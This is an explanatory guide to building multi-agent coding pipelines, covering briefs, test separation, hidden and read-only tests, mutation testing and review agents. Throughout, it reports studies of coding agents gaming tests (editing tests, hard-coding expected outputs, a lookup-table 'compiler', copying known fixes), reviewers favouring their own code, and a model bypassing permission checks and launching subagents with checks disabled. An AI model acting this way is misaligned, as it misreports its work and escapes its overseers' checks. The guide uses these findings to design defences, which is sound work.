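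Any default keeps the reward aligned with G, but some defaults are easier to learn from. In another experiment, agents chose music formats, and a default of "no format" worked much worse than a default of all the formats. Even a good default has limits, because, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes, a group's scores cannot in general be both aligned with the whole and completely free of the other agents' influence.

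For n agents, the calculation requires evaluating the program n + 1 times, once with everything included and once for each agent with its contribution removed. It can take more computation during training, because later agents might have acted differently if an earlier one had contributed nothing, and they have to be run again to find out.

Recent attempts to train language models this way have had mixed success. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the result of two agents working together with the result when one is absent. This often improved mathematical reasoning, but the gains varied between models and datasets. Unlike software, mathematics problems also don't have interfaces that two patches can break. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one method in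 its collection that estimates the value of single messages by removing or replacing them. That method needs more computation as the number of messages and the length of the run increase.

A developer can also use individual credit to select agents without training them. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) selected subagents for repairing software from a set of generated candidates. A subagent that often works alongside strong ones will have a high team success rate even if it contributes little, so *BOAD* used a language model to read each run and rate how much each subagent had helped. The best two subagents by this measure solved 20.0% of the problems, compared with 15.3% for the best two by team success. With three subagents, the figures were 16.3% and 11.3%. Rating a run this way takes less computation than calculating a true difference reward, which requires repeating the run without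 the subagent, but the rating is easier to get wrong.

In a pipeline whose agents only receive prompts, the equivalent is to run the whole program's tests with and without each patch. Ten patches need 11 runs, so a 20-minute test suite takes 3 hours and 40 minutes of machine time, though the runs can happen in parallel and need no further model calls. The comparison is less informative when other patches use code from the one being tested, because removing that patch may stop the program from compiling, which makes its contribution look enormous even if the code is mediocre.

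A negative result is enough to reject a patch, but the agent also needs to know what to change. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) makes this point about agents that search for improvements using their own tests. More searching may only solve the wrong problem more accurately, and a rejection doesn't show them how to search better. In the paper's example, where lower scores are better, repairing a data format raises the local score by 1 but lowers the global score by 1. Subtracting 2 from the repair's local score makes the agent prefer the repair. A supervisor that works through prompts can do something similar by sending back the failed whole-program test with its expected and actual results.

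### What to write in the brief

The simplest addition to a brief is an acceptance condition that every agent shares, such as the price example's rule about reads after a price change. It widens a coder's goal beyond its own tests and gives the integrator a reason not to delete a feature. But each agent can check the condition only in its own version of the program, so somebody must test it again after the merge. Sharing the condition may also lead an agent to edit other agents' code, so the brief should list the files each agent may change.

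Stating which goal takes priority helps when an agent can see that two goals conflict. In the brief for their main experiment, Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They didn't say which mattered more, and three of the five models cheated in 65% to 86% of their runs. When they added a sentence that gave the specification priority over a contradicting test and allowed agents to report the conflict, no agent cheated in 280 runs across seven models.

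Two of those models had never cheated in the main experiment, so only the 200 runs of the other five are informative. The result is still striking for one sentence. However, Ozer and Nti added this condition after their registered study, and each task involved only one small function with an obvious contradiction. The sentence also combined a priority with permission to report, so it is unclear from this experiment which part made the difference.

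General appeals to honesty seem less dependable. *CheatBench* (2026) added either "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work to the instructions of several agents. These additions could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the own-work reminder. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the instructions asked for a demonstration of chess ability against other players instead of a win against the best chess algorithms. Accurately describing the wanted result in a brief may therefore reduce cheating more than a warning does, although no experiment here compares the two directly on a team's code.

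Requiring subagents to report effects outside their own part gives others information they might not ask for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined 2,500 runs in which agents with separate workspaces served different people or organisations. It found that agents asked others for information only when their task instructions directed them to, even though they had a directory of the other agents. Subagents of one supervisor have fewer reasons to withhold information, but they may still not ask for it unless instructed to. A subagent's report should state the rule that others must follow, such as "every write to the price table must now clear the cache".

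An agent should be allowed to return "cannot be done as specified" when its requirements contradict each other. If only success is accepted, an agent given such requirements has to guess or cheat. An agent could also use this option as an easy way to finish, so the brief should require it to name the two requirements that conflict and give an input for which no result satisfies both. If an agent returns many tasks this way, someone should check a few of its claims before changing the requirements.

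A brief for the bulk update could combine all four remedies:

> Add a function that updates many prices at once. You are finished when its tests and all existing tests pass, and a read after any price change returns the new price. Correct prices take priority over speed. Change prices only through the existing update function. Do not edit the tests. Report every rule, function or data format outside your own files that you changed or relied on. If the task cannot be done as specified, stop and name the conflicting requirements, with an example.

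No experiment has tested this exact combination. The closest evidence on shared work is *Worse Together* (2026), which covers four environments where several users had requests. It found that giving each user a separate agent often worked worse than using one coordinator, partly because agents stopped participating, left work unfinished or never received a request. A team lead or added guidance could recover performance in controlled settings. To find out whether a longer brief does the same in a particular pipeline, a developer can run a sample of past jobs several times with both the old and new wording and score only the merged program.

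## Giving the tests to one agent and the code to another

The brief for the bulk update forbids the coder to edit the tests, so someone else has to write them. Many pipelines use a separate testing agent. Lyu and colleagues found that coders tend to stop once their own checks pass. A second agent also reads the requirement afresh, so its tests may contradict the coder's interpretation. A contradiction is useful because it shows that at least one of them has made a mistake.

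Even with the work divided, the coder may write code that works only for the tests it can see, or it may edit or disable the tests. The tester may read the finished code and write tests that confirm what the code does instead of checking it against the requirement. Both agents may also misread the requirement in the same way, in which case passing the tests is little evidence that the code is correct.

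### Ten items, or more than ten

Suppose a shop wants a 5% discount on orders of 10 or more items, and each item costs $20. The coder writes the condition as "quantity > 10", so an order of exactly 10 items gets no discount. The tester reads this code, works out what it returns for five quantities, and uses those values as the expected results.

| Items | Total from the code | Expected, from the code | Result | Expected, from the requirement | Result |
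|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 | pass | $20 | pass |
| 9 | $180 | $180 | pass | $180 | pass |
| 10 | $200 | $200 | pass | $190 | **fail** |
| 11 | $209 | $209 | pass | $209 | pass |
| 20 | $380 | $380 | pass | $380 | pass |

All five of the tester's tests pass. They also run every line of the function, so a coverage report would show 100%. If the tester had worked from the requirement, four of the tests would have been the same, and only the test for 10 items would have exposed the fault.

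The $200 test is worse than no test. When someone later corrects the condition to "quantity >= 10", the total for 10 items becomes $190 and the test fails. An agent whose goal is to keep all the tests passing may then undo the correction.

### Tests that protect a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often models write such tests. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults in each, such as an altered comparison, and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

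Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, like the $200 test. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and exposed the fault. Most of the rest passed on both versions, and the others failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the new test treated that error as the expected result.

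These rates come from a small model that had no separate statement of what the code should do, and from faults that the developers' tests had already missed. A tester with a clear requirement should do better. Still, tests that protected the fault outnumbered those that exposed it by at least three to one in every project.

Part of the problem is the common rule of keeping a generated test only if it passes on the current code. In this experiment, every test that exposed a fault failed on the current code, and the researchers had those tests only because they kept failing tests that an ordinary tool would have discarded. In a pipeline, a new test that fails should therefore go to the supervisor before anyone deletes it or changes it to pass.

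Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and the tests that protected them through each project's later changes, and 83% to 91% of the tests still protected their fault at the end. Developers' own tests caught 36% of these faults at some point in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that tests written by language models for 24 Java projects mainly captured what a program did, not what its developers intended. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models a plain-language requirement and no code for each of ten real bugs. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test, though quality varied widely between bugs and models. Ma wrote each requirement by hand from the difference between the faulty and the corrected code, so it described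 exactly the behaviour in question, which requirements in everyday projects rarely do.

### Coders that cheat the tests

A correct test can still fail to control what the coder does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the function must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the answer is 2 (the numbers 12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. Any program that passes the altered test therefore violates the description.

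The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter algorithmic problems. Each task had a "one-off" version, with one wrong expected value, and a "conflicting" version, with an extra test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers let agents read and edit the tests and submit several times, but told them not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one.

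GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, including code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected value, or that counted calls to a function and gave a different answer the second time. One GPT-5 program returned an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

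On the short problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting tasks with looser instructions and on 1% with strict ones. On SWE-bench, the same kind of change only reduced cheating from 66% to 54%. Strict instructions are worth including, but they don't replace control over the tests.

Newer models seem to cheat less on such tasks, though they haven't stopped. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% of the time when instructed not to. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively. The problems may differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so these rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints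 or falsely claim to have finished. But *CheatBench*, which covers coding and other kinds of work, found in September 2026 that frontier models were still highly prone to cheating.

### Passing the visible tests only

Most test suites leave parts of the requirement untested rather than contradicting it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents saw a full specification and a set of tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features without adding requirements.

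Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler only looked up the stored outputs, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program that chose between the two versions used only the visible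 scores, so it picked the table.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which normally means raising a score without doing what it is supposed to measure. But by their own classification, deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. This resembles the stale price, except that one agent wrote both parts. A gap is therefore a reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't by itself show that the coder cheated.

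### When both agents misread the requirement

Suppose the coder and the tester each have a 10% chance of reading "from 10 items" as "more than 10". If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%. The chance that the code is wrong even though it passes the test for 10 items is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.81}\approx1.2\%$$

But agents that run the same model may well misread the same phrase. If the tester repeats the coder's misreading 60% of the time, both are wrong in 6% of cases and both are right in 86%. Passing the test then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 0.06/0.92, or about 6.5%. If the readings were independent, it would lower the chance to 1.2%.

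These numbers are invented, and the real overlap will vary with the models and the requirement. Using a different model for the tester might reduce the overlap, but both agents would still be reading the same ambiguous sentence. A worked example from the person who ordered the program, such as "Ten items at $20 cost $190", is better protection because it leaves much less room for a shared mistake.

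### Writing the tests before the code

The tester can avoid copying the code's behaviour by writing the tests from the requirement and the agreed interface before the code exists. For each requirement, it should write an ordinary case, cases at and around any limit, and a case the program must reject. The supervisor then checks that every requirement has at least one test.

This last check matters because agents leave out requirements. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, had agents build Python projects from requirements documents, and even the best met only about half of the requirements. The agents fell short mainly because they omitted requirements and checked their own work poorly, and less because they wrote faulty code.

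Developers can easily forget to test cases that a program should reject. Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on a C compiler that a team of Claude agents had written. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the tests used in that project had to be "nearly perfect". The compiler passed 97.8% of Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3% of their hidden ones. Almost the whole difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that gave a function too many arguments. The compiler's developers had relied on a test collection that checked only whether valid programs worked.

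Writing tests first requires an extra agent run and delays the coder. The supervisor also has to choose function names and arguments in advance, or the tests won't fit the finished code. Zeng and colleagues handled mismatches by having another agent adapt existing tests to each new program, and technical restrictions prevented that agent from changing the program. A pipeline can do the same, but because the adapting agent reads the code, it should change only how a test calls the program and keep the expected results as they are.

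### Hiding some tests and locking the rest

Some of the tests should be hidden from the coder. For the discount, the coder could see the example of 10 items at $20, while the hidden tests use 9, 10 and 11 items at other prices. Code that returns $190 only for the visible example would fail the hidden tests.

Moving the hidden tests to another folder may not keep them from the coding agent, which can search the project's version history or the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real bugs that developers have already fixed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Hidden tests therefore need their own storage and permissions, which someone has to maintain. They also cover only a sample of cases, so a program that passes them can still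 be wrong.

The coder needs to read the visible tests but not to change them. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, making the tests read-only prevented edits and preserved most of the benefit of seeing them. Agents could still write code for particular test inputs or change how values are compared, so some tests should stay hidden as well.

Permissions can also fail. Anthropic found that in rare cases Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, and in very rare cases it started subagents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A supervisor can reduce the damage by running the final tests in a separate environment with a clean copy of the test files. Locking the tests causes little trouble in ordinary work, but when a new requirement makes an old test wrong, the coder has to wait for the tester to update it.

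### Planting faults to check the tests

Mutation testing checks whether the tests can detect faults. A tool makes one small change to the program, runs the tests, then restores the program and tries another change. Each altered program is called a "mutant". If no test fails on a mutant, either the tests have a gap or the change doesn't affect what the program does.

Take a correct version of the discount code, which applies the discount to "10 or more" items, and tests for 1, 9, 11 and 20 items:

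| Change to the program | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Discount of 6% instead of 5% | 11 and 20 items |
| "9 or more" | 9 items |
| "more than 10" | none |
| "more than 9" | none |

The change to "more than 10" shows that the suite needs a test for exactly 10 items. No test could detect the change to "more than 9", because it means the same as "10 or more" when quantities are whole numbers. A tester that keeps trying to write one will waste its time.

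Mutation testing also cannot show that the expected results are right. Suppose the program contains the original mistake, "more than 10", and the tests include the one that expects $200. If the tool changes the condition to "10 or more", that test fails, and the suite gets credit for catching a fault even though the change corrected the program. Someone still has to compare the expected results with the requirement.

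Charoosaei and colleagues used 60,780 mutants for 145 pull requests, or about 420 each. If the relevant tests took 10 seconds per mutant, one pull request would need 70 minutes of machine time, while a random sample of 30 mutants would need 5 minutes. The existing tests caught 59% of the mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. With up to eight attempts, a model found tests that could detect 41% of the missed mutants in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. The rest were either equivalent to the original program or hard to catch, and deciding which takes further work.

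### Letting the coder challenge a test

Tests written in advance will sometimes be wrong. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, 16% to 37% of the generated tests failed on both the faulty and the correct code. The rate may differ for tests based on a requirement.

The brief for the bulk update already lets an agent report conflicting requirements. The coder should be able to challenge a test in the same way, by naming the test, quoting the requirement and giving the result it considers correct. The supervisor compares the test with the requirement, and if the test is wrong, the tester corrects it. If the requirement allows both the tester's reading and the coder's, the supervisor asks the person who ordered the program.

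Zhong and colleagues tried a simpler version that let an agent stop and flag a task for human attention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered success on ordinary tasks. Each objection also takes the supervisor's time, though the quotation and the expected result make unfounded ones easier to reject.

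### Whether hidden tests withhold useful feedback

One objection is that a coder can't repair a failure it never sees. Zhong and colleagues' results partly support this. Hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made agents worse at the original, possible tasks. When agents could submit repeatedly and learn which tests had failed, their average success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the conflicting tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

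Showing the coder more tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so 9 points is about one test. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More feedback seems to help when the agent can already do the work and only needs to learn what is missing.

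A pipeline can keep most of the benefit by hiding only part of the suite. The coder still sees the whole requirement and examples of each feature, and it can write its own tests. If a hidden test fails, the supervisor can first describe the failure in general terms, such as "orders at the discount limit have the wrong total". If the coder can't find the fault from that, the supervisor can hand over the test with its expected and actual results. The tester then has to replace that test with one that uses different values, because the coder has seen it.

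The hidden tests should run only when the coder claims to be finished. If they ran after every edit, the coder could keep trying variations until one passed, and even a "pass" or "fail" with no details would gradually reveal what the tests check. Some of the hidden tests also have to run on the merged program, since good tests of each half didn't prevent clashes in the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues.

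## Using a review agent

A review agent reads the code, so it can reason about inputs that no test covers. Given the rule that orders of 10 or more items get a discount, it can tell without running the code that "quantity > 10" is wrong. It would almost certainly have caught the table of stored outputs that Codex submitted as a compiler. It can also look for problems that are hard to detect by comparing outputs with expected values, such as a function that duplicates an existing one.

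A review agent can complete its task by delivering a verdict or a list of findings, even if they are wrong. The quickest way to do this is to comment on the changed lines and approve, but a reviewer told to find problems may report some even when the code has none. It may also demand something the user has ruled out, such as an extra database check in an import that the user wanted to be as fast as possible.

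### Wrong approvals and false alarms

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured both wrong approvals and false alarms. They collected 109 faulty programs from each of ten models, all submitted as finished, and paired each program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then judged the 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written them.

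Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, approved 77% to 95% of the faulty programs. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The table shows how reliable these verdicts would be if 100 out of 1,000 patches were faulty. It uses the measured rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which best distinguished correct programs from faulty ones, and for GPT-6 Astra.

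| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches rejected | 23 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct patches rejected | 70 of 900 | 526 of 900 |
| Rejections that are justified | 25% | 10% |
| Approved patches that are faulty | 8.5% | 9.7% |

Before the review, 10% of the patches were faulty, so approval by either model hardly changes the odds that a patch is faulty. The faulty programs were hard to catch, since their authors had already considered them finished, but a reviewer in a pipeline mostly sees patches of this kind.

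Review agents look better on benchmarks that count only the bugs they find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,000 confirmed bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests that contained them, and had agents review those pull requests. Claude Opus 5 described 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important findings, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. But every pull request contained a known bug, and false findings didn't lower the score. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and the study doesn't measure how many were wrong. On a company's private code, detection fell by as much as 25.5%.

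Older models and commercial tools have done worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on 174 known defects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although the language models grading the reviews rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged this reviewer by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it finds.

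Bugs outside the changed lines are harder to find. Yang and colleagues estimate that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the change. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so failing to open the right file was rarely the problem. They spent about 8% of their steps running code. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request both described what the code was supposed to do.

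In the price example, a reviewer of the bulk update needs to see the merged program, or at least agent A's patch, to find the stale price.

### Whether a model favours its own code

Some models are more likely to approve a faulty program if they wrote it themselves. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three GPT models approved 68% to 82% of their own faulty programs but 37% to 52% of those written by other models. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs than of other models' correct programs, so they were more lenient towards their own work whether or not it was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 approved 91% of its own faulty programs and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

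Models may favour their own code because of its style, not because they recognise it as theirs. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models to choose the better of two short Python solutions without telling them who wrote each one. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solution to DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while a neutral model chose Haiku's 63.4% of the time. The gap disappeared after they removed comments and type hints and replaced the names of local variables. This was the only clear case of a model favouring its own code, and most of the models were small, so style may not explain the GPT results.

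Switching to another model from the same developer may not remove the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025), a general study of language models as judges, found that Claude and GPT models gave higher scores to answers from their own families, though Llama and Mistral models did not.

A model from another developer may also notice different faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

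### Starting the reviewer with a clean context

Yan reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and that about 58% of those bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. He says the review works best when the coder and the reviewer share no context beforehand.

Yan's explanation is partly that after hours of work, the coder has a long context full of commands, abandoned ideas and old errors, and models tend to reason less well as their context grows. The reviewer starts with only the change and looks up whatever else it needs. Without the specification, it also has to work out from the code what the program does, so it may question an instruction that the coder simply followed, such as a user's request for an insecure design. Yan adds that two agents running the same model don't share the bias of one person doing both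 jobs, because their behaviour depends on their context. The GPT models' leniency towards their own programs is evidence against this claim.

These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and Yan doesn't explain how they were measured. He doesn't report how many pull requests the figures cover, who decided which findings were real bugs, how many findings were false or how many bugs the reviewer missed. He also gives no numbers for the comparison between clean and shared context. In an independent test, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review agents including Cognition's found only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

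Other sources offer only weak evidence that a reviewer benefits from a clean context. Song compared reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the conversation that had produced the work, using the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and the original conversations 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) supports a narrower claim, that a second review works better in a fresh session than in the same session as the first review.

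A reviewer can start with a clean context even though Yan generally advises sharing as much context as possible between agents. That advice is meant to prevent agents from making conflicting decisions about the code, and a reviewer that changes nothing cannot directly cause such a conflict. Its uninformed comments do little harm if someone with the full context checks them. At Cognition, the coder compares each finding with the user's instructions before acting on it. Yan considers this check essential for preventing endless loops, work outside the task and changes that disobey the user. But the coder can dismiss valid criticism of its own work, so it should give a written reason for each dismissal.

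A reviewer with a clean context should still see the original request. Without it, nothing about "quantity > 10" looks wrong, even if the discount starts at 10 items. However, when Song withheld the requirements from GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, F1 changed by 3 points or less, with no test of significance. The reviewer should not see the coder's conversation or the coder's explanation of why the patch is correct, which can mislead, as the Selenium case shows.

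### When a fix breaks something else

A reviewer that rewrites the code can do more harm than good. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model solved 116 programming problems and a second returned either the same solution or a corrected one, without running the code. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failed solutions and broke 5 working ones. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's failed solutions and broke 13 working ones, in one case by replacing a working method with a new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues concluded from the cases they read that small repairs tended to help and rewrites tended to harm, but they didn't count how many of each there were.

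Leaving the edits to the coder, as in a single-writer arrangement, avoids careless rewrites by the reviewer, but the coder's repairs can also introduce faults. Suppose a patch has F faults on average. In each round, the reviewer finds a share d of them, and the coder repairs those and also acts on w false findings. If each of these changes introduces r new faults on average, the number of faults after the round is

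$$F' = (1-d)F + r(dF+w)$$

With d = 0.4, w = 2 and r = 0.1, a patch that starts with 2 faults has about 1.5 after one round, 1.1 after two and 0.9 after three. But a patch that starts with an average of 0.3 faults has about 0.4 after one round. The break-even point is rw/(d(1 − r)), or about 0.56 faults. These numbers are invented, and the faults that remain after several rounds are probably harder to find. Still, the formula helps explain why review harmed Claude's drafts, most of which already worked. Ignoring false findings also helps, because the break-even point is zero when w is zero.

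### A loop in three rounds

Suppose agent B's bulk update changes each price through the program's existing update function. A nightly job uses the same function to set some products' prices to −1, an undocumented convention for taking them off sale.

| Round | Reviewer's demand | Coder's change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Validate the input, because a bulk file can contain negative prices | Make the update function reject every negative price | The bulk-update tests pass, but the nightly job stops with an error |
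| 2 | Let the nightly job set −1 again | Remove the check | The nightly job works, but a bulk file can set a price of −5 |
| 3 | Validate the input, because a bulk file can contain negative prices | Check the file in the bulk update, before it calls the update function | Both work |

The reviewer's first request, for validation, is reasonable, but the coder puts the check in a function that other code uses. If the reviewer then looked only at the changed lines, it would find the validation and approve the patch, and the nightly job would fail after the merge. The loop reaches a second round only because the reviewer searches for the function's other callers and runs the job.

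In the third round, a reviewer with a clean context repeats the first demand because it has no record of why the check was removed. The coder could easily restore the check, and the cycle would then repeat indefinitely. The coder finds a solution because the supervisor notices the repetition and sends both demands together: bulk files must not set negative prices, and the nightly job must still be able to set −1.

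The supervisor therefore needs a record of every finding, what the coder did about it and why. But showing the reviewer this record could undo some of the benefit of a clean context. Song describes a pilot in which review stages that could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them. In another of Song's earlier studies, a repeated review increased false findings by 62% without catching more errors. Neither study has been peer reviewed. It seems safer for the supervisor to compare the new findings with the record after the reviewer has finished.

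### What to hand the reviewer

The reviewer should get the original request, the patch, the full code with the patch applied, and permission to run the program but not to edit it. If other agents have changed the same data or functions, it needs their patches too. For a large project, the supervisor should add rules that the reviewer cannot infer from the code, such as what a price of −1 means.

A scenario may direct the reviewer's attention better than a checklist. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) cites a 1995 controlled experiment in which people who inspected requirements using scenarios found more faults than those who used a checklist or no set method. For the merged price service, the scenario could be "Read a price, change it by every available route, and read it again after each change".

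The brief can also include an instruction to list all findings in order of severity. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this raised detection by up to 5.8 percentage points and cost by about 10%, although Claude Opus 5 gained little or nothing. Using several agents for the review raised detection by up to 4.7 points at more than five times the cost. A longer list will probably contain more false findings, so each finding needs evidence.

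### Evidence and blocking findings

A finding should identify the requirement and include an example that someone else can run:

> The requirement is "No product is on sale at a negative price." Uploading a bulk file with a price of −5 should produce an error, but the program stores −5. The nightly job calls the same update function as the upload, with −1.

The last line would have prevented the broken nightly job in the three-round example. The finding also leaves the repair to the coder, who knows more about the user's instructions.

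Agents repair their work more easily when they are told specifically what failed. Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that their work had failed, and repeated the message after each unsuccessful repair. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of that message.

A failing test from a reviewer still doesn't prove that the code is faulty. When four models wrote whole test suites from a specification, between 44% and 70% of the suites rejected a correct program written by a human developer. Before the reviewer's finding can block a merge, the supervisor therefore has to check the test against the requirement, as it does when the coder challenges a test. If the reviewer and the tester disagree about the requirement, someone else has to decide between them.

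| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A reproducible failure that violates a stated requirement | Blocks the merge |
| Existing code that worked before the patch and fails with it | Blocks the merge, unless the user asked for the change in behaviour |
| A plausible security hole that nobody can safely reproduce | Blocks the merge until a person has examined it |
| A suspected fault without an example | The coder investigates once and records the result |
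| A suggestion about names, style or structure | The coder may ignore it |
| A demand that contradicts the user's instructions | The coder makes no change, and the supervisor informs the user if the risk is serious |

A review agent's approval should carry little weight by itself. Pereira and colleagues advise using these agents to assist people, not to decide what gets merged. Yang and colleagues would allow fully automated review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and want an accountable person to make the final decision on anything important.

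### Ending the loop

The loop can end when no blocking finding remains open and the whole program's tests pass on the latest version. It should not wait for a review with no findings, because a reviewer can nearly always suggest something. The supervisor should also stop the loop early if a finding returns after the coder has resolved it, or if a repair brings back an old failure. It then sends the conflicting demands to the coder together, as in the third round of the example. If no program could satisfy both demands, it asks the user instead.

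The number of rounds still needs a fixed limit, and three is a sensible starting point. When given only the failure message, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 had repaired about 30% of their failures after one round and 54% to 59% after eight, but no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Those messages came from hidden tests, so they always pointed to real failures. A reviewer's findings are less reliable, so a loop based on them may stop being useful sooner.

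The supervisor should keep the patch from every round, because the last version isn't always the best. Cuadron and Gupta also ran projects of 20 consecutive requests in which the agent got one chance to repair each failure. Most models completed more projects this way, but the share of projects in which a previously passing test failed at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. If a blocking finding is still open at the limit, the supervisor can go back to the version that passes the most whole-program tests and give it to a person, along with the open findings.

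Before relying on a reviewer, a team can test it on 50 past changes with known bugs and 50 that proved sound, and record the missed bugs and false alarms. With 50 changes per group, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a reviewer that approves almost everything or rejects half of the correct work. Occasional false alarms do little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected one in ten correct submissions, the share of completed projects fell by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the checks.

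## Dividing code changes among several writing agents

When several agents write code for the same program, the supervisor has to decide how to divide the work, what the agents must agree on before they start, and whether they write at the same time or one after another. These decisions affect each other. A good division leaves the agents less to agree on, and an agent that writes second can read the first agent's code instead of relying on a description of it.

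### Where to cut the work

In a 1972 paper, Parnas recommended listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each one to a module that hides it from all the others. He argued against dividing a program by the steps it carries out. For writing agents, that would mean one writes the input, another the processing and a third the output. His example was a program that produces an alphabetical index. A change in how the program stored its lines of text affected every module when he divided it by steps, but only one module when that module hid the storage.

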